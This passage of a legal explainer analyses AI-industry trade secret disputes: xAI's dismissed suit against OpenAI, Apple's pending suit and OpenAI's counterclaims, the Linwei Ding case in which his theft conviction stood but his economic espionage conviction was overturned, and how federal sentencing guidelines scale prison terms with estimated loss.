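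Lin dismissed this complaint on February 24, 2026. At that stage, a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would plausibly make the defendant liable. Lin could therefore assume, without deciding, that some of the eight had stolen files. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft*, she concluded that xAI had sued the wrong party even if the thefts were significant.

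A company that hires someone who stole a trade secret is liable only if it induced the theft, acquired the secret with reason to know that it was stolen, or used it. Lin found no facts in xAI's complaint to support any of these, and wrote that allegations "about the conduct of OpenAI itself" were "notably absent". xAI had not described anything OpenAI did to induce a theft, or alleged that any of the former employees used a stolen secret after they arrived. Against OpenAI, it alleged only that eight people had gone there at about the same time. That is consistent with a campaign of theft, but also with a competitor offering better pay, and several colleagues often follow the first one to leave.

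Lin gave xAI three weeks to file a better complaint. xAI asked for a six-month pause to look for more facts, which OpenAI called an attempt to "bully" former employees. Lin refused because xAI should have investigated enough before it sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

A company in xAI's position needs facts to keep its suit alive, but the most useful facts are in the other side's documents, which it needs the suit to obtain. There is a good reason for the rule. If suspicion were enough, a lab could sue every competitor that hired one of its researchers and read the competitor's internal messages. xAI also had more ways to get facts than most plaintiffs, because it could question Li and examine his devices through its separate suit against him.

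Perhaps for that reason, xAI's March complaint centered on Li, who had given a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI alleged that OpenAI wanted secrets related to Grok 4, a model released in July 2025, because it knew that its next update to ChatGPT "could not compete" on complex reasoning. OpenAI was supposedly behind in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, and more generally in post-training, the work done on a model after its initial training on huge amounts of text. Li understood both, and Stempel (2026) reported in *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* that xAI wanted the court to infer that OpenAI had used the presentation to learn what he knew.

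Lin dismissed the case again on June 15, for two main reasons. The first was that xAI had not shown inducement. xAI treated a question about a candidate's earlier work as encouragement to reveal trade secrets from that work, but Lin called such questions "a routine part of the hiring process," as quoted in MLex's *Musk's xAI loses US trade secret case against OpenAI* (2026). She took the same view of OpenAI's efforts to work out where in the company Li would fit best, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

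Second, even if Li did reveal something confidential in his presentation, xAI's complaint gave no good reason to think that the OpenAI engineers knew he might have done so.

Lin also warned that a ruling for xAI could expose employers to liability "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work". She dismissed the suit with prejudice, so xAI cannot file it again, and said that another attempt to fix the complaint would be futile. xAI could still appeal, but Law360's *X.AI Corp. et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al* (2025), a running list of coverage of the case, shows no appeal.

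The ruling is good for engineers. A candidate who cannot talk about past work has little to offer an employer, and the opposite decision would have made every interview in the industry a legal risk. But xAI's underlying worry is also reasonable, because an important idea in AI can take one sentence to explain. A lab that wants a competitor's secrets could ask a candidate an open question and hear them without being told that any of it was confidential.

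Lin's reasoning does not make asking about past work safe in every case. She wrote that merely asking was not enough "without more", so asking could be enough when combined with other facts. The conduct would be much harder to describe as routine if a recruiter asked for the exact reward settings of an unreleased model, or if an engineer watched a candidate show slides marked "confidential" and copied the method the next week.

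Tishler drew a stricter lesson in comments to Ars Technica, which her firm, Beck Reed Riden, collected in *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit*. She said that xAI had to show that OpenAI "actually received and used" the secrets, and that suspicious timing, aggressive recruiting and even downloaded files were not enough. Her point about use probably overstates the law, since the federal act also covers knowingly acquiring a secret. But she is right about the evidence, because a company that can prove neither receipt nor use has shown only that its former employee behaved badly.

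### Apple v. OpenAI: what Apple alleges

Apple sued OpenAI on July 10, 2026, in the same federal district but before a different judge, Edward Davila. The case is about the consumer devices OpenAI is developing, not its AI models. The other defendants are io Products, a hardware company that former Apple executives founded and OpenAI bought for about $6.5 billion, and two former Apple employees, Chang Liu and Tang Yew Tan. Apple accuses the defendants of violating the Defend Trade Secrets Act and also accuses Liu and Tan of breaking their contracts with Apple. OpenAI and both men deny the allegations, and no court has yet decided whether they are true.

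The most detailed allegations are in Apple's *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026). Liu, an electrical engineer, left Apple for OpenAI in January 2026 after eight years. Apple alleges that he kept a work laptop and found, a few weeks later, that a bug still let him into Apple's network storage. He wrote to a colleague still at Apple: "LOL, I found out I can access the [network storage], so funny." He then alledgedly downloaded dozens of confidential files, including a presentation on making and testing circuit boards, while he was developing hardware for OpenAI. Apple also says that he advised the colleague on how to copy files without alerting the security team, and on which unannounced products to study before her own interview at OpenAI, which she joined in April.

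Tan is the more important defendant because, as OpenAI's chief hardware officer, he speaks for the company in a way that an ordinary engineer does not. He previously spent 24 years at Apple, where he ran product design for the iPhone and Apple Watch. According to Apple, he used a secret project name to ask a job candidate about the plan for an unannounced product. He allegedly told candidates who still worked at Apple to bring "actual parts" to their interviews for "show and tell" sessions. One replied that he "didn't even know we could take those from the office". Apple also says that Tan and his colleagues gave new hires an internal document on its security procedures for departing employees before those hires had told Apple they were leaving.

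Apple also alleges that OpenAI itself told candidates to bring prototypes and design files, and to talk about how they chose components and suppliers. It says the defendants had one of Apple's suppliers use a secret metal-finishing technique for OpenAI, after misleading the supplier into thinking that Apple had agreed. In February, five months before it sued, Apple wrote to OpenAI to raise its concerns and ask about precautions. Apple says it never got an answer.

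Apple expanded its claims in August. It told the court it had reason to believe that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information when they left for OpenAI, and called this "misappropriation at the organizational level", as Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets* reported. By Apple's count, more than 400 of its former employees work at OpenAI, so the 11 are under three percent of them, too few to show a company policy. The 11 include only people Apple had found by searching its own systems.

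Apple may be claiming too much, as Waymo did. Its complaint lists five broad categories of secrets that cover nearly everything the company does to design, build and ship a product. They include failed approaches, supplier names and even the knowledge of how all its operations fit together. A jury will need something narrower, such as the circuit-board presentation or the metal-finishing technique, which a witness can explain and an expert can compare with OpenAI's work.

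OpenAI responded publicly in *Apple is getting this wrong*, which links to emails and messages. It says Apple employees contacted Liu after he left to ask for his help in finding information. It also says former Apple employees often still have access to Apple files, without wanting it or even knowing, because Apple does not manage system access properly when people leave. It says Tan was always clear with his team that OpenAI did not want Apple's secrets.

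The point about access could help OpenAI in two ways. If Apple's own staff asked Liu to look for files, his visits to the network look less like theft. And if Apple routinely let former employees keep their access, it may not have taken reasonable measures to protect its secrets. Apple responds to the second argument that the bug was rare and previously unknown, that it fixed the bug quickly, and that server logs show no theft by the few other people affected. Courts have not required perfect security, so Apple probably has the stronger case on that point. Neither argument explains the alleged request for actual parts.

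### What the court has ordered so far

After filing the suit, Apple offered not to seek a preliminary injunction if OpenAI agreed to five demands. 9to5Mac reported that OpenAI agreed to stop accessing or using Apple's confidential information, to halt any ongoing use or disclosure, and to preserve all evidence. It would not agree to forensic inspections of devices and accounts, or to search its own systems for Apple's information. Apple then asked the court for an injunction. It argued that it would suffer irreparable harm if its secrets "get embedded in" OpenAI's products and operations, according to Fortune's *OpenAI fires back at Apple* (2026).

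OpenAI refused the two demands that would have produced evidence. A company that says it has none of a rival's secrets gives up little by promising to stop using them, and the rival can hardly check that promise without looking inside the company.

On October 13, Davila granted part of Apple's request, ordering the defendants to produce some records on a faster schedule than usual and allowing Apple to question three individuals, OpenAI and io Products under oath. The order did not decide whether any of Apple's claims were true, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) pointed out. But Davila called Apple's concerns about the preservation of some evidence "well-taken", according to Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*. Two weeks later, he ordered OpenAI to provide more information about its employees'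 devices and its recruiting, as AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026) reported.

Davila had also said that he was "highly likely" to grant Apple's injunction. OpenAI then volunteered not to use the disputed information while the case continues, according to AppleInsider's *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets* (2026). It also agreed to make forensic copies of 14 employees' devices (Levytam, *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets*, 2026). By November, Apple was saying publicly that OpenAI "has already been ordered to stop using" its confidential information, but the October reports describe a promise by OpenAI. A judge can turn such a promise into an order if both sides consent, and breaking it would then be contempt of court. The order would still not be a finding that OpenAI had stolen or used anything.

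The trial should begin on July 19, 2027, a little over a year after Apple sued, according to *A trial date is set in Apple and OpenAI's ongoing legal battle* (Sellers, 2026). OpenAI could be selling products by then, so much of the case's practical value to Apple is in what it gets before the trial, such as OpenAI's promise, the copied devices and the sworn testimony.

### OpenAI's counterclaims

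OpenAI countersued on November 27. Its central accusation, according to CBS News' *OpenAI countersues Apple over allegations of stealing trade secrets* (2026), is that Apple sets up departing employees to be accused of theft. The filing alleges that Apple encourages its staff to use personal Apple devices and accounts for work, makes it hard for them to separate their own data from the company's when they leave, and continues to access the accounts after they have left. OpenAI says this lets Apple accuse "virtually any departing employee" of keeping its secrets, and calls it "a trap that can be sprung" whenever Apple wants to slow down a competitor.

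The accusation is unproven, but it describes a real weakness in this kind of evidence. Many people have old work files in a personal cloud account and could not say which ones. If keeping such files were enough to show theft, a large employer could sue almost any former employee it chose. Apple replied that its case is about employees who deliberately stole, accessed and used its information, "not about inadvertent retention". The messages attributed to Liu, if genuine and complete, support Apple's reply as it applies to him, but they provide little evidence about the 11 others.

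OpenAI and the two men also object to how Apple got its evidence, saying that Apple monitored Liu's personal messages without authorization after he left. Apple says it found the messages on work laptops it owns. Both could be true, since a personal messaging account can copy its contents to any computer where the user has signed in.

OpenAI also accuses Apple of stealing its secrets. Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026) reported that a former Apple worker spent six months at OpenAI and then returned to Apple. OpenAI told the court in October that he had sent more than 100 confidential files about its unreleased hardware to personal accounts, including images of devices and information about suppliers. OpenAI now suggests that he may have joined to steal them. Apple said in October that it had investigated, found no confidential OpenAI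 information, and wanted more specific details.

OpenAI may have a claim against the worker because he sent 100 files to a personal account. To win against Apple, OpenAI will have to show that Apple sent him, knowingly received the files or used them. His return to Apple is suspicious, but so was the departure of eight xAI employees for OpenAI, and xAI lost because it could not meet the same burden.

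### Why Apple has got further than xAI

Both companies sued OpenAI over former employees and alleged that some of those employees took files. Apple also made specific allegations about OpenAI's own behavior.

| What can make the new employer liable | What xAI alleged about OpenAI | What Apple alleges about OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Inducing a theft or disclosure | Recruiters asked Li about his past work and had him give a presentation | A senior executive asked candidates to bring parts, and OpenAI asked for prototypes and design files |
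| Knowing, or having reason to know, that information was secret | No facts showing that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might reveal secrets | The executive knew Apple's secret project names and exit procedures, and Apple sent a warning letter in February |
| Using the secret | No facts about use at OpenAI | A supplier carried out a secret metal-finishing technique for OpenAI |
| Result so far | Dismissed with prejudice | Faster access to evidence, a promise not to use the information, and a trial date |

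The allegation about parts is probably the most damaging. An engineer can describe past work without breaking any promise, and doesn't need a component from an unreleased phone to demonstrate skill. If Apple can prove that Tan asked for parts, OpenAI will find it hard to rely on Lin's remarks about routine interviews, which do not bind Davila anyway.

Other companies can copy Apple's warning letter, which costs little to send. A new employer that has received one will have trouble claiming that it had no reason to suspect anything. The letter works best if it names people and files. A rival learns nothing new from a general reminder that trade secrets exist, and if a lab sends one after every resignation, people will soon stop taking its letters seriously.

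Much of Apple's advantage came from luck, however. It knows what OpenAI's recruiters allegedly said because candidates left the messages on Apple's computers. Apple claims that Liu told his colleague to switch to a separate messaging app. If everyone had been that careful from the start and used personal phones, Apple might have had little more than a list of departures and some odd entries in its server logs. Its case against Liu would have survived, but its case against OpenAI would have looked much more like xAI's.

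Another reason AI labs will often be in a worse position than Apple is that a training method may leave no trail when it passes to a rival. A researcher can explain it in an interview in ten minutes, without a document, and the rival can have it running by the end of the month. Taking hardware secrets tends to leave evidence, because someone has to carry a part out of the building, send a drawing or instruct a supplier. The same is true of a lab's code and model weights, and xAI got its order against Li quickly because he had apparently taken files.

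## Why did the economic espionage case against a Google engineer fail after the jury had convicted him?

Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, copied more than a thousand confidential documents about the supercomputers on which Google trains its AI models. He then started a company in China that promised to build the same kind of machine. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven counts of economic espionage. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him of all the espionage counts. Ding had taken the documents in the case by April 2023 but did not begin dealing with Chinese state bodies until that autumn. Chhabria did not think a reasonable jury could infer from those later dealings that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese state when he took the documents. The theft convictions stand, with a prison sentence of just under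 a year.

The prosecutors had better evidence than Waymo or xAI had. Google's logs recorded which files Ding took and when, and he had advertised his plans on a stage in Beijing. But the prosecutors could not show that he meant to benefit the Chinese government when he took the files.

### What Ding copied

Ding, a Chinese national with a master's degree from the University of Southern California, joined Google in 2019 after working at two American chip companies. He worked on the software for Google's supercomputing data centers. Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips working together. Google designs one kind of chip for this, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), according to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). It buys another, the graphics processing unit (GPU), and builds its own machines and software around it.

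Ding transferred 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages in all, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors charged 105 of them, about one in twelve, as trade secrets. None of the charged secrets was a model or a training recipe. They fell into seven categories:

1. specifications for the four main components of the TPU;
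2. the design, performance and operation of TPU chips, machines and systems;
3. the software that manages TPUs and divides work among them;
4. the design, performance and operation of Google's GPU machines and systems;
5. the software that manages GPUs and divides work among them;
6. a chip component for Google's SmartNIC, a network card that moves data quickly between machines;
7. the SmartNIC's networking software.

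For each category, prosecutors charged one count of theft and one count of economic espionage. Both counts concerned the same documents and the same copying, but only the espionage count required proof about a foreign beneficiary.

Ding had kept notes on his work laptop since his first day, on his projects, a self-help book, and how to communicate with colleagues. The Wire China describes how he came to use this habit to take files. He copied text and screenshots from Google's internal network into the Notes app, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded the PDFs to a personal Google account. He uploaded the first 129 on May 21, 2022. By the end of July he had uploaded nearly 600, including 55 of the documents prosecutors later called trade secrets.

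Google's systems recorded this activity but did not flag it as suspicious. The software that tracks uploads and downloads logs about six million events a day, and it relies on clues such as a document's author or the folder it came from. Matt Linton, a member of Google's security team, testified that Ding's copying and pasting had removed those clues. The records were detailed enough to reconstruct the theft later, but nobody at Google looked at them for 19 months.

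### The two start-ups

Ding had been talking to a recruiter in China since 2020. The recruiter put him in touch with six companies, without much success. One thought he had too little GPU experience, and another worried that his experience was too specific to Google.

In May 2022, the month of the first upload, Ding had a video call with Yuan Ye, the chairman of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology. Rongshu was a data security start-up backed by the payments company Ant Group. In June, Yuan offered to make Ding chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month, and Ding accepted while keeping his job at Google.

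That August, Yuan asked Ding to tell Rongshu's software team about Google's internal document library and whether it was confidential. Ding replied that the documents were confidential, but that a person's knowledge was not once they had left the job. This is fairly close to the legal rule on an engineer's general skill. But Ding had not left his job, and by then he had hundreds of the documents in his own account.

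Ding spent the following winter in China. ChatGPT had just come out, and he and Yuan decided to build a supercomputer that could train large language models. In March 2023, they hired a consultancy to help them raise $5 million to $8 million, and Yuan named the project Zhisuan, which means "smart computing". They pitched it to several venture capital firms in April, but none invested, and one wanted more technical detail. Assistant US Attorney Molly Priedeman told the jury that Ding uploaded more Google documents when investors asked for details, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

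Ding resigned from Rongshu in late April and continued with Zhisuan without Yuan. On May 30, he applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up incubator whose founder, Lu Qi, once ran Microsoft's search engine. Prosecutors said Ding deceived the incubator as well as Google by submitting a video of Google's technology as a demonstration of his own product. They said he also listed a Google vice president he had never met as a reference and gave an email address that he had set up himself. Someone using that address agreed to a phone call, and the next day Ding downloaded a voice-changing program to his work laptop. MiraclePlus accepted him and later took seven percent of his company.

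State bodies became involved only after that. Ding incorporated Shanghai Zhisuan Technology in October 2023. In early November, he wrote to Lu that Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, would invest 10 million yuan if Lu took part too. The next day he met officials from a government-sponsored technology park in Chongqing. Zhisuan also signed an agreement with a university institute in Sichuan to apply jointly for public research projects.

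On November 24, he presented the company to investors in Beijing. In his slides, he described himself as one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build a computing platform of this size, and proposed to "replicate and upgrade" the one he had worked on at Google. He listed Sugon, a state-owned supercomputer company, among the prospective customers. Around the same time, he applied to a government talent program in Shanghai, one of many that recruit researchers from abroad, and wrote that he would help China catch up in computing infrastructure.

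### How Google found out

Google questioned Ding once before it understood what he had done. On December 2, 2023, he uploaded another 66 files, to a second personal account. Some contained information about Google employees, so the security team suspected that he was about to change jobs and recruit colleagues. An investigator, Bradley Fuller, called him by video on December 8, while Ding was in China. Ding said he had no other job and was not looking for one. He signed an affidavit stating that he had deleted any Google files in his possession, and Fuller closed the case.

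Ding had also given his employee badge to his intern, who scanned it at the office to make it look as if Ding was there. According to the US Department of Justice, Google has an automatic alert, the "Impossible Location Signal", that should go off when an employee's badge and network connection are in different places. Google did not notice the mismatch in Ding's case.

A tip from outside Google exposed Ding in the last days of December, just after he had resigned. The tipster, who has not been publicly identified, told the company about his presentation in Beijing. Google suspended his network access within about an hour and searched his past activity. The next morning, Ding got into the office on a guest badge and deleted thousands of PDFs from his laptop before Google locked it remotely. The company referred the case to the FBI on January 5, 2024, and agents broke down his front door on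 January 6. He had a one-way ticket to Beijing for January 7.

If the tip had come ten days later, Ding would probably have been in China with the files, out of reach of an American court. But the FBI lost some evidence in its haste. During the search, Ding told agents that he took the notes "only for my career", but a judge barred the interview from trial because they had not read him his rights. Losing the interview may have helped the prosecution as much as it hurt, because the remark undermines the defense to theft but also suggests that he was not thinking of the Chinese government.

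### From four theft counts to fourteen counts

The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), filed that March, charged the engineer with four counts of trade secret theft but not with espionage. In February 2025, a grand jury replaced it with a new indictment containing the seven theft counts and seven espionage counts that went to trial.

The new indictment already contained the weakness that later undid the espionage counts. All 14 counts covered the period from early June 2022 to April 17, 2023. But under the heading about Ding's intent to benefit the Chinese government, prosecutors listed three documents: a November 2023 presentation that cited Chinese AI policy, the talent program application from that December, and a December 14 internal memo about selling services to government agencies and universities. The earliest dates from seven months after the charged thefts ended.

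Ding asked Chhabria to dismiss the espionage counts, arguing that espionage requires a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft and that he had never disclosed the secrets to one. Chhabria rejected both arguments in June 2025, as MLex's *Ex-Google engineer must face US indictment for AI trade secret theft* (2025) and Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025) reported. Although the word "espionage" appears in the title of section 1831, the text requires only that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. The thief does not have to contact a government or hand anything over.

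A person who never meets a foreign official can commit economic espionage. Chhabria accepted that the memo about government customers, if the allegations were true, described the kind of intent the law requires. But he doubted the prosecutors' other theory, that Ding wanted to advance China's national AI goals. It seemed "dubious" to him that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese state "as opposed to benefiting himself through an opportunity" the state was providing. He also warned prosecutors that proving an intent to benefit China as a country would not be enough.

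Chhabria's 2025 ruling is consistent with the acquittal 14 months later, in 2026, when he decided that the prosecutors had not proved what the ruling required. A judge who is asked to dismiss an indictment does not weigh the evidence, so the problem with the dates could remain unresolved until the trial.

### The trial

The trial lasted 11 days in January 2026. Casey Boome, another prosecutor, told jurors that Ding's crime was to build a company in China on stolen technology and then offer to help a foreign government build the same thing. It was not a crime, Boome said, to leave Google, to start a company in China or "to want to help China succeed". Prosecution experts testified that the documents would let Ding skip much of the design work on an AI supercomputer, which had taken Google more than ten years.

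Ding's lawyers presented him as an ordinary Silicon Valley employee with one foot out the door, who took notes to remember his own work. They made three main arguments:

- **The documents were not trade secrets.** More than 160,000 people at Google could open many of them, some had no confidentiality notice, and some of the information was in published patents.
- **Ding never did anything with them.** Prosecutors had no evidence that he sent them to anyone, or even opened them after the upload.
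- **They were not enough to build anything.** A defense expert, Steve Novak, found it "very implausible" that someone could replicate Google's system, or parts of it, from the 105 documents.

The argument about access was probably the strongest of these. Courts let a company share secrets with employees who need them, but 160,000 people cannot all need the internal specifications of a chip. Such broad access also conflicts with the indictment, in which prosecutors wrote that only employees whose jobs related to the subject could see the charged secrets. But Google could point to its guards, confidentiality agreements, security training and activity logs, and the law requires only reasonable measures.

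The other two arguments have less force under section 1832. A prosecutor does not have to show that the thief used a secret, which Waymo struggled to prove about Uber. And a document can have economic value without being enough to build a supercomputer, since it might save a competitor six months on one component.

The jurors had to mark which documents they considered trade secrets. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported that they took about three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts. That is less than two minutes per document, even if they spent no time on Ding's intent. In the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, an FBI official called the verdict the first conviction for economic espionage related to AI.

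### Why the dates mattered

A federal judge can overturn a guilty verdict with a judgment of acquittal only if the evidence, read in the way most favorable to the prosecution, was too weak for any reasonable jury to convict. Ding did not meet that standard on the theft counts. Chhabria upheld those convictions on June 29, 2026, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). Earlier that month, he had also denied a new trial over the selection of jurors.

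He put off the espionage counts because a basic rule of criminal law requires the guilty intent to exist at the time of the guilty act. Suppose an employee steals a customer list in March to start her own business, and in October gets the idea of selling it to a foreign ministry. She committed theft of trade secrets in March, and her later idea does not turn that theft into economic espionage, although she may commit a new crime if she acts on it.

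Ding's files and his dealings in China, set side by side, look much like this example.

| Period | Google's files | Dealings in China |
|---|---|---|
| May to July 2022 | Uploads nearly 600 documents, including 55 of the 105 charged | Job offer from Rongshu |
| August 2022 to April 2023 | Uploads the other 50 charged documents | Works with Rongshu; pitches Zhisuan to venture capital firms |
| May to August 2023 | Last regular upload, on May 2 | Applies to MiraclePlus and joins its program |
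| September to November 2023 | None of the charged copying | Incorporates Zhisuan; talks to a state-owned company, a government technology park and a university |
| December 2023 | Uploads 66 other files; downloads the earlier files to his own laptop | Applies to a state talent program; plans to sell to government agencies |

All of the charged copying is in the first two rows, and the evidence about the Chinese state is in the last two. At a hearing after the trial, Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to infer that Ding had the intent in April from what he did in September or October.

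Chhabria acquitted Ding of the seven espionage counts on August 20 because prosecutors had not presented enough evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). In the passage quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria found that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China had ties to the government, or that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone in the government. At most, Chhabria wrote, Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" by the last months of 2023.

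That last phrase implies that even the autumn evidence was weak, which is easier to dispute than the point about timing. A government that buys a supercomputer benefits from it, even if the seller cares only about the price, and in 2025 Chhabria himself had accepted planned sales to government bodies as the right kind of intent. The same ruling held that a thief need not disclose the secrets to anyone. The lack of ties and of a plan to hand over secrets therefore matters only as a gap in the evidence of Ding's intent. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* observed that intent to benefit a foreign government usually shows up in messages, payments or a documented relationship. Prosecutors had no such evidence from before April 2023.

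Ding's clumsiness also helped him. Chhabria described his conduct as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Adams and Brown (2026), two practicing lawyers, also count the defendant's ineptitude and the timing among the things that can undermine proof of intent in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*. Their point makes sense here because prosecutors needed the jury to believe that Ding was already working toward Chinese state customers while he was copying files, and his record looks more like improvisation than a long-term plan. He went from one job interview to another, joined a data security company, failed to raise money and started again.

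### The government's reply

Prosecutors gave two answers. Boome argued that the plan was older than the autumn of 2023, and that a reasonable jury could find that "even as far back as May 2022" Ding had thought of the plan he eventually carried out, which was to make his company succeed by working with Chinese state bodies.

But hardly any of that plan existed in May 2022. Ding was looking for a salaried job, ChatGPT's release was six months away, and nobody had yet proposed Zhisuan. By the end of July, Ding had taken more than half of the charged documents out of Google. Boome's argument works better for the last uploads, in the spring of 2023. Ding was at least trying to raise money for a supercomputer by then, though even then he was approaching venture capital firms.

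The other answer, from Priedeman, was that Ding had committed one continuing crime. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the stolen documents from his cloud account to his personal laptop. Priedeman called the uploads and the download "different means of committing the same crime", with the same secrets and the same goal. If that is right, the crime was still under way when Ding was dealing with state bodies, so there was no gap in time between the two.

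Chhabria objected to Priedeman's description of the events as a single theft. He said the theft was complete in April, and asked how a download eight months later could be the same crime. Most people would probably describe the events as Priedeman did, because someone who moves files from an employer to a cloud account, and then to a laptop just before flying abroad, seems to be carrying out one theft. Chhabria's more basic objection was that the jury had never heard this theory. Prosecutors had told jurors about the download but had not argued that Ding committed theft of trade secrets by making it, and without a theft in December there could be no economic espionage that month.

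Grant Fondo, one of Ding's lawyers, said that prosecutors could have fixed this "with a few sentences" at trial. The objection matters because defendants prepare their case around the accusation prosecutors make. If prosecutors had called the December download a theft, the defense could have replied that Ding took nothing from Google that day, because he only moved files he already had. The jurors might have rejected that reply, but they never had to consider it.

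Prosecutors could probably have avoided the problem when they drafted the new charges in early 2025. Section 1831 forbids downloading or possessing a stolen trade secret as well as taking it. Ding still had the files in his account in autumn 2023, and he downloaded them days after signing the affidavit that he had deleted everything. An espionage count dated December 2023 would have covered an act from the same period as the evidence of intent, though it might still have failed, given Chhabria's view of that evidence.

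A conspiracy charge can also cover a longer period, because the crime is the agreement and lasts as long as the agreement does. Prosecutors won a conspiracy conviction against a man named Zheng, who had sought partnerships and funding for his businesses from Chinese government bodies and universities. The jury did not convict him on several other counts. According to a summary by Midpage, a legal research service, the appeals court agreed with Chhabria's reading of section 1831 and did not require a foreign government to have coordinated anything. To prove a conspiracy in Ding's case, however, prosecutors would have had to show that he had a partner who knew about the stolen files, and they had no evidence that Ding had shown the files to anyone.

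Prosecutors have proved economic espionage in another Silicon Valley case, that of Hao Zhang. Judge Davila sentenced him after a four-day trial without a jury, the US Department of Justice announced. Zhang had filed patents in his own name on technology he knew was stolen from an American chip company, and his venture partnered with Tianjin University, a state university. Prosecutors could therefore point to a state institution inside the business itself, which they could not do with Rongshu or Zhisuan.

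The July 2026 bill would make a case like Ding's much easier to win, because it would count any organization domiciled in China as a foreign instrumentality. Rongshu was based in Beijing, so prosecutors would have had to show only that Ding intended or knew that Rongshu would benefit. They would not have needed to tie the copying to a state-owned customer or a talent program. The dates would have been no obstacle, since Ding was working with Rongshu for most of the period when he was copying files.

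### The sentence and the appeals

On September 1, 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding on the theft counts alone to 12 months minus one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered restitution of nearly $190,000. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reported a fine of $2,500, but Business Today (2026) reported $25,000.

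Ding's sentence is probably a day short of a year because of immigration law. He has a green card, and a theft offense with a prison term of a year or more can count as an "aggravated felony", which makes deportation very hard to avoid. But federal prisoners earn time off for good conduct only on sentences of more than a year, so someone sentenced to a year and a day could get out earlier than Ding.

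Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October, the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, as Hess reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026).

The government can appeal the acquittal because a jury had already convicted Ding, and an appeals court could restore that verdict without a second trial. Prosecutors normally cannot appeal an acquittal, since the Constitution forbids trying someone twice for the same crime. The Justice Department had not announced an appeal when the ruling came out. To win one, it would have to persuade the appeals court that a reasonable jury could have inferred from Ding's actions in the autumn of 2023 what he had intended by that April.

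## What punishment do convicted trade secret thieves receive?

Convicted trade secret thieves usually receive a small fraction of the maximum sentence. The seven theft convictions that still stand against Ding carry up to 70 years in total, and he got just under one year. Levandowski faced up to 330 years when he was indicted, got 18 months, and served none of it because he was pardoned. Two other engineers or executives convicted only of trade secret theft got about four and seven years in 2025 and 2026. The longest sentences, 14 and 20 years, went to people also convicted of economic espionage, but others convicted of that crime got two years or less.

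American courts can seldom punish a foreign company that receives a stolen secret. In February 2026, the US government began sanctioning such companies under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act.

### From loss to prison term

The statutory maximum applies to each count, so prosecutors can raise the total by charging more documents separately. This has little effect on the sentence because judges start from the federal sentencing guidelines, which normally treat several thefts from one employer as a single offense and recommend a range based mainly on the total loss. The guidelines have been advisory since a Supreme Court ruling in 2005. A judge must calculate the range but may go above or below it.

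Suppose an engineer with no criminal record copies an AI lab's training recipe and pleads guilty to one count of theft of trade secrets, and the judge estimates the loss at $10 million. Under the guidelines in force in November 2025, the calculation would go roughly like this:

1. Theft starts at offense level 6.
2. A loss of between $9.5 million and $25 million adds 20 levels, for a total of 26.
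3. Abusing a position of trust, or using a special skill to commit the crime, adds 2, for a total of 28.
4. Pleading guilty early takes off 3, leaving 25.
5. Having no criminal record usually takes off another 2, leaving 23.

For a first offender, level 23 means 46 to 57 months in prison, most of which comes from the estimated loss. The engineer would face a very different range for copying the same files if the judge had valued them differently.

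| Estimated loss | Levels added for loss | Final level | Recommended prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| None that prosecutors can prove | 0 | 4 | 0 to 6 months |
| $1 million | 14 | 17 | 24 to 30 months |
| $10 million | 20 | 23 | 46 to 57 months |
| $600 million | 30 | 33 | 135 to 168 months, which the maximum for one count cuts to 120 |

Levandowski had admitted a loss of up to $1.5 million, and prosecutors requested a 27-month sentence, which is in the middle of the second row's range.

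A foreign connection affects the sentence less than the size of the loss does. Under the guidelines, raising the loss from $1 million to $10 million adds 6 levels. The guidelines add 2 levels if the thief knew or intended that the secret would leave the country, or 4 if the thief knew or intended that the offense would benefit a foreign government. In the $10 million example, those 4 levels would raise the range to 70–87 months.

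### What is an unused secret worth?

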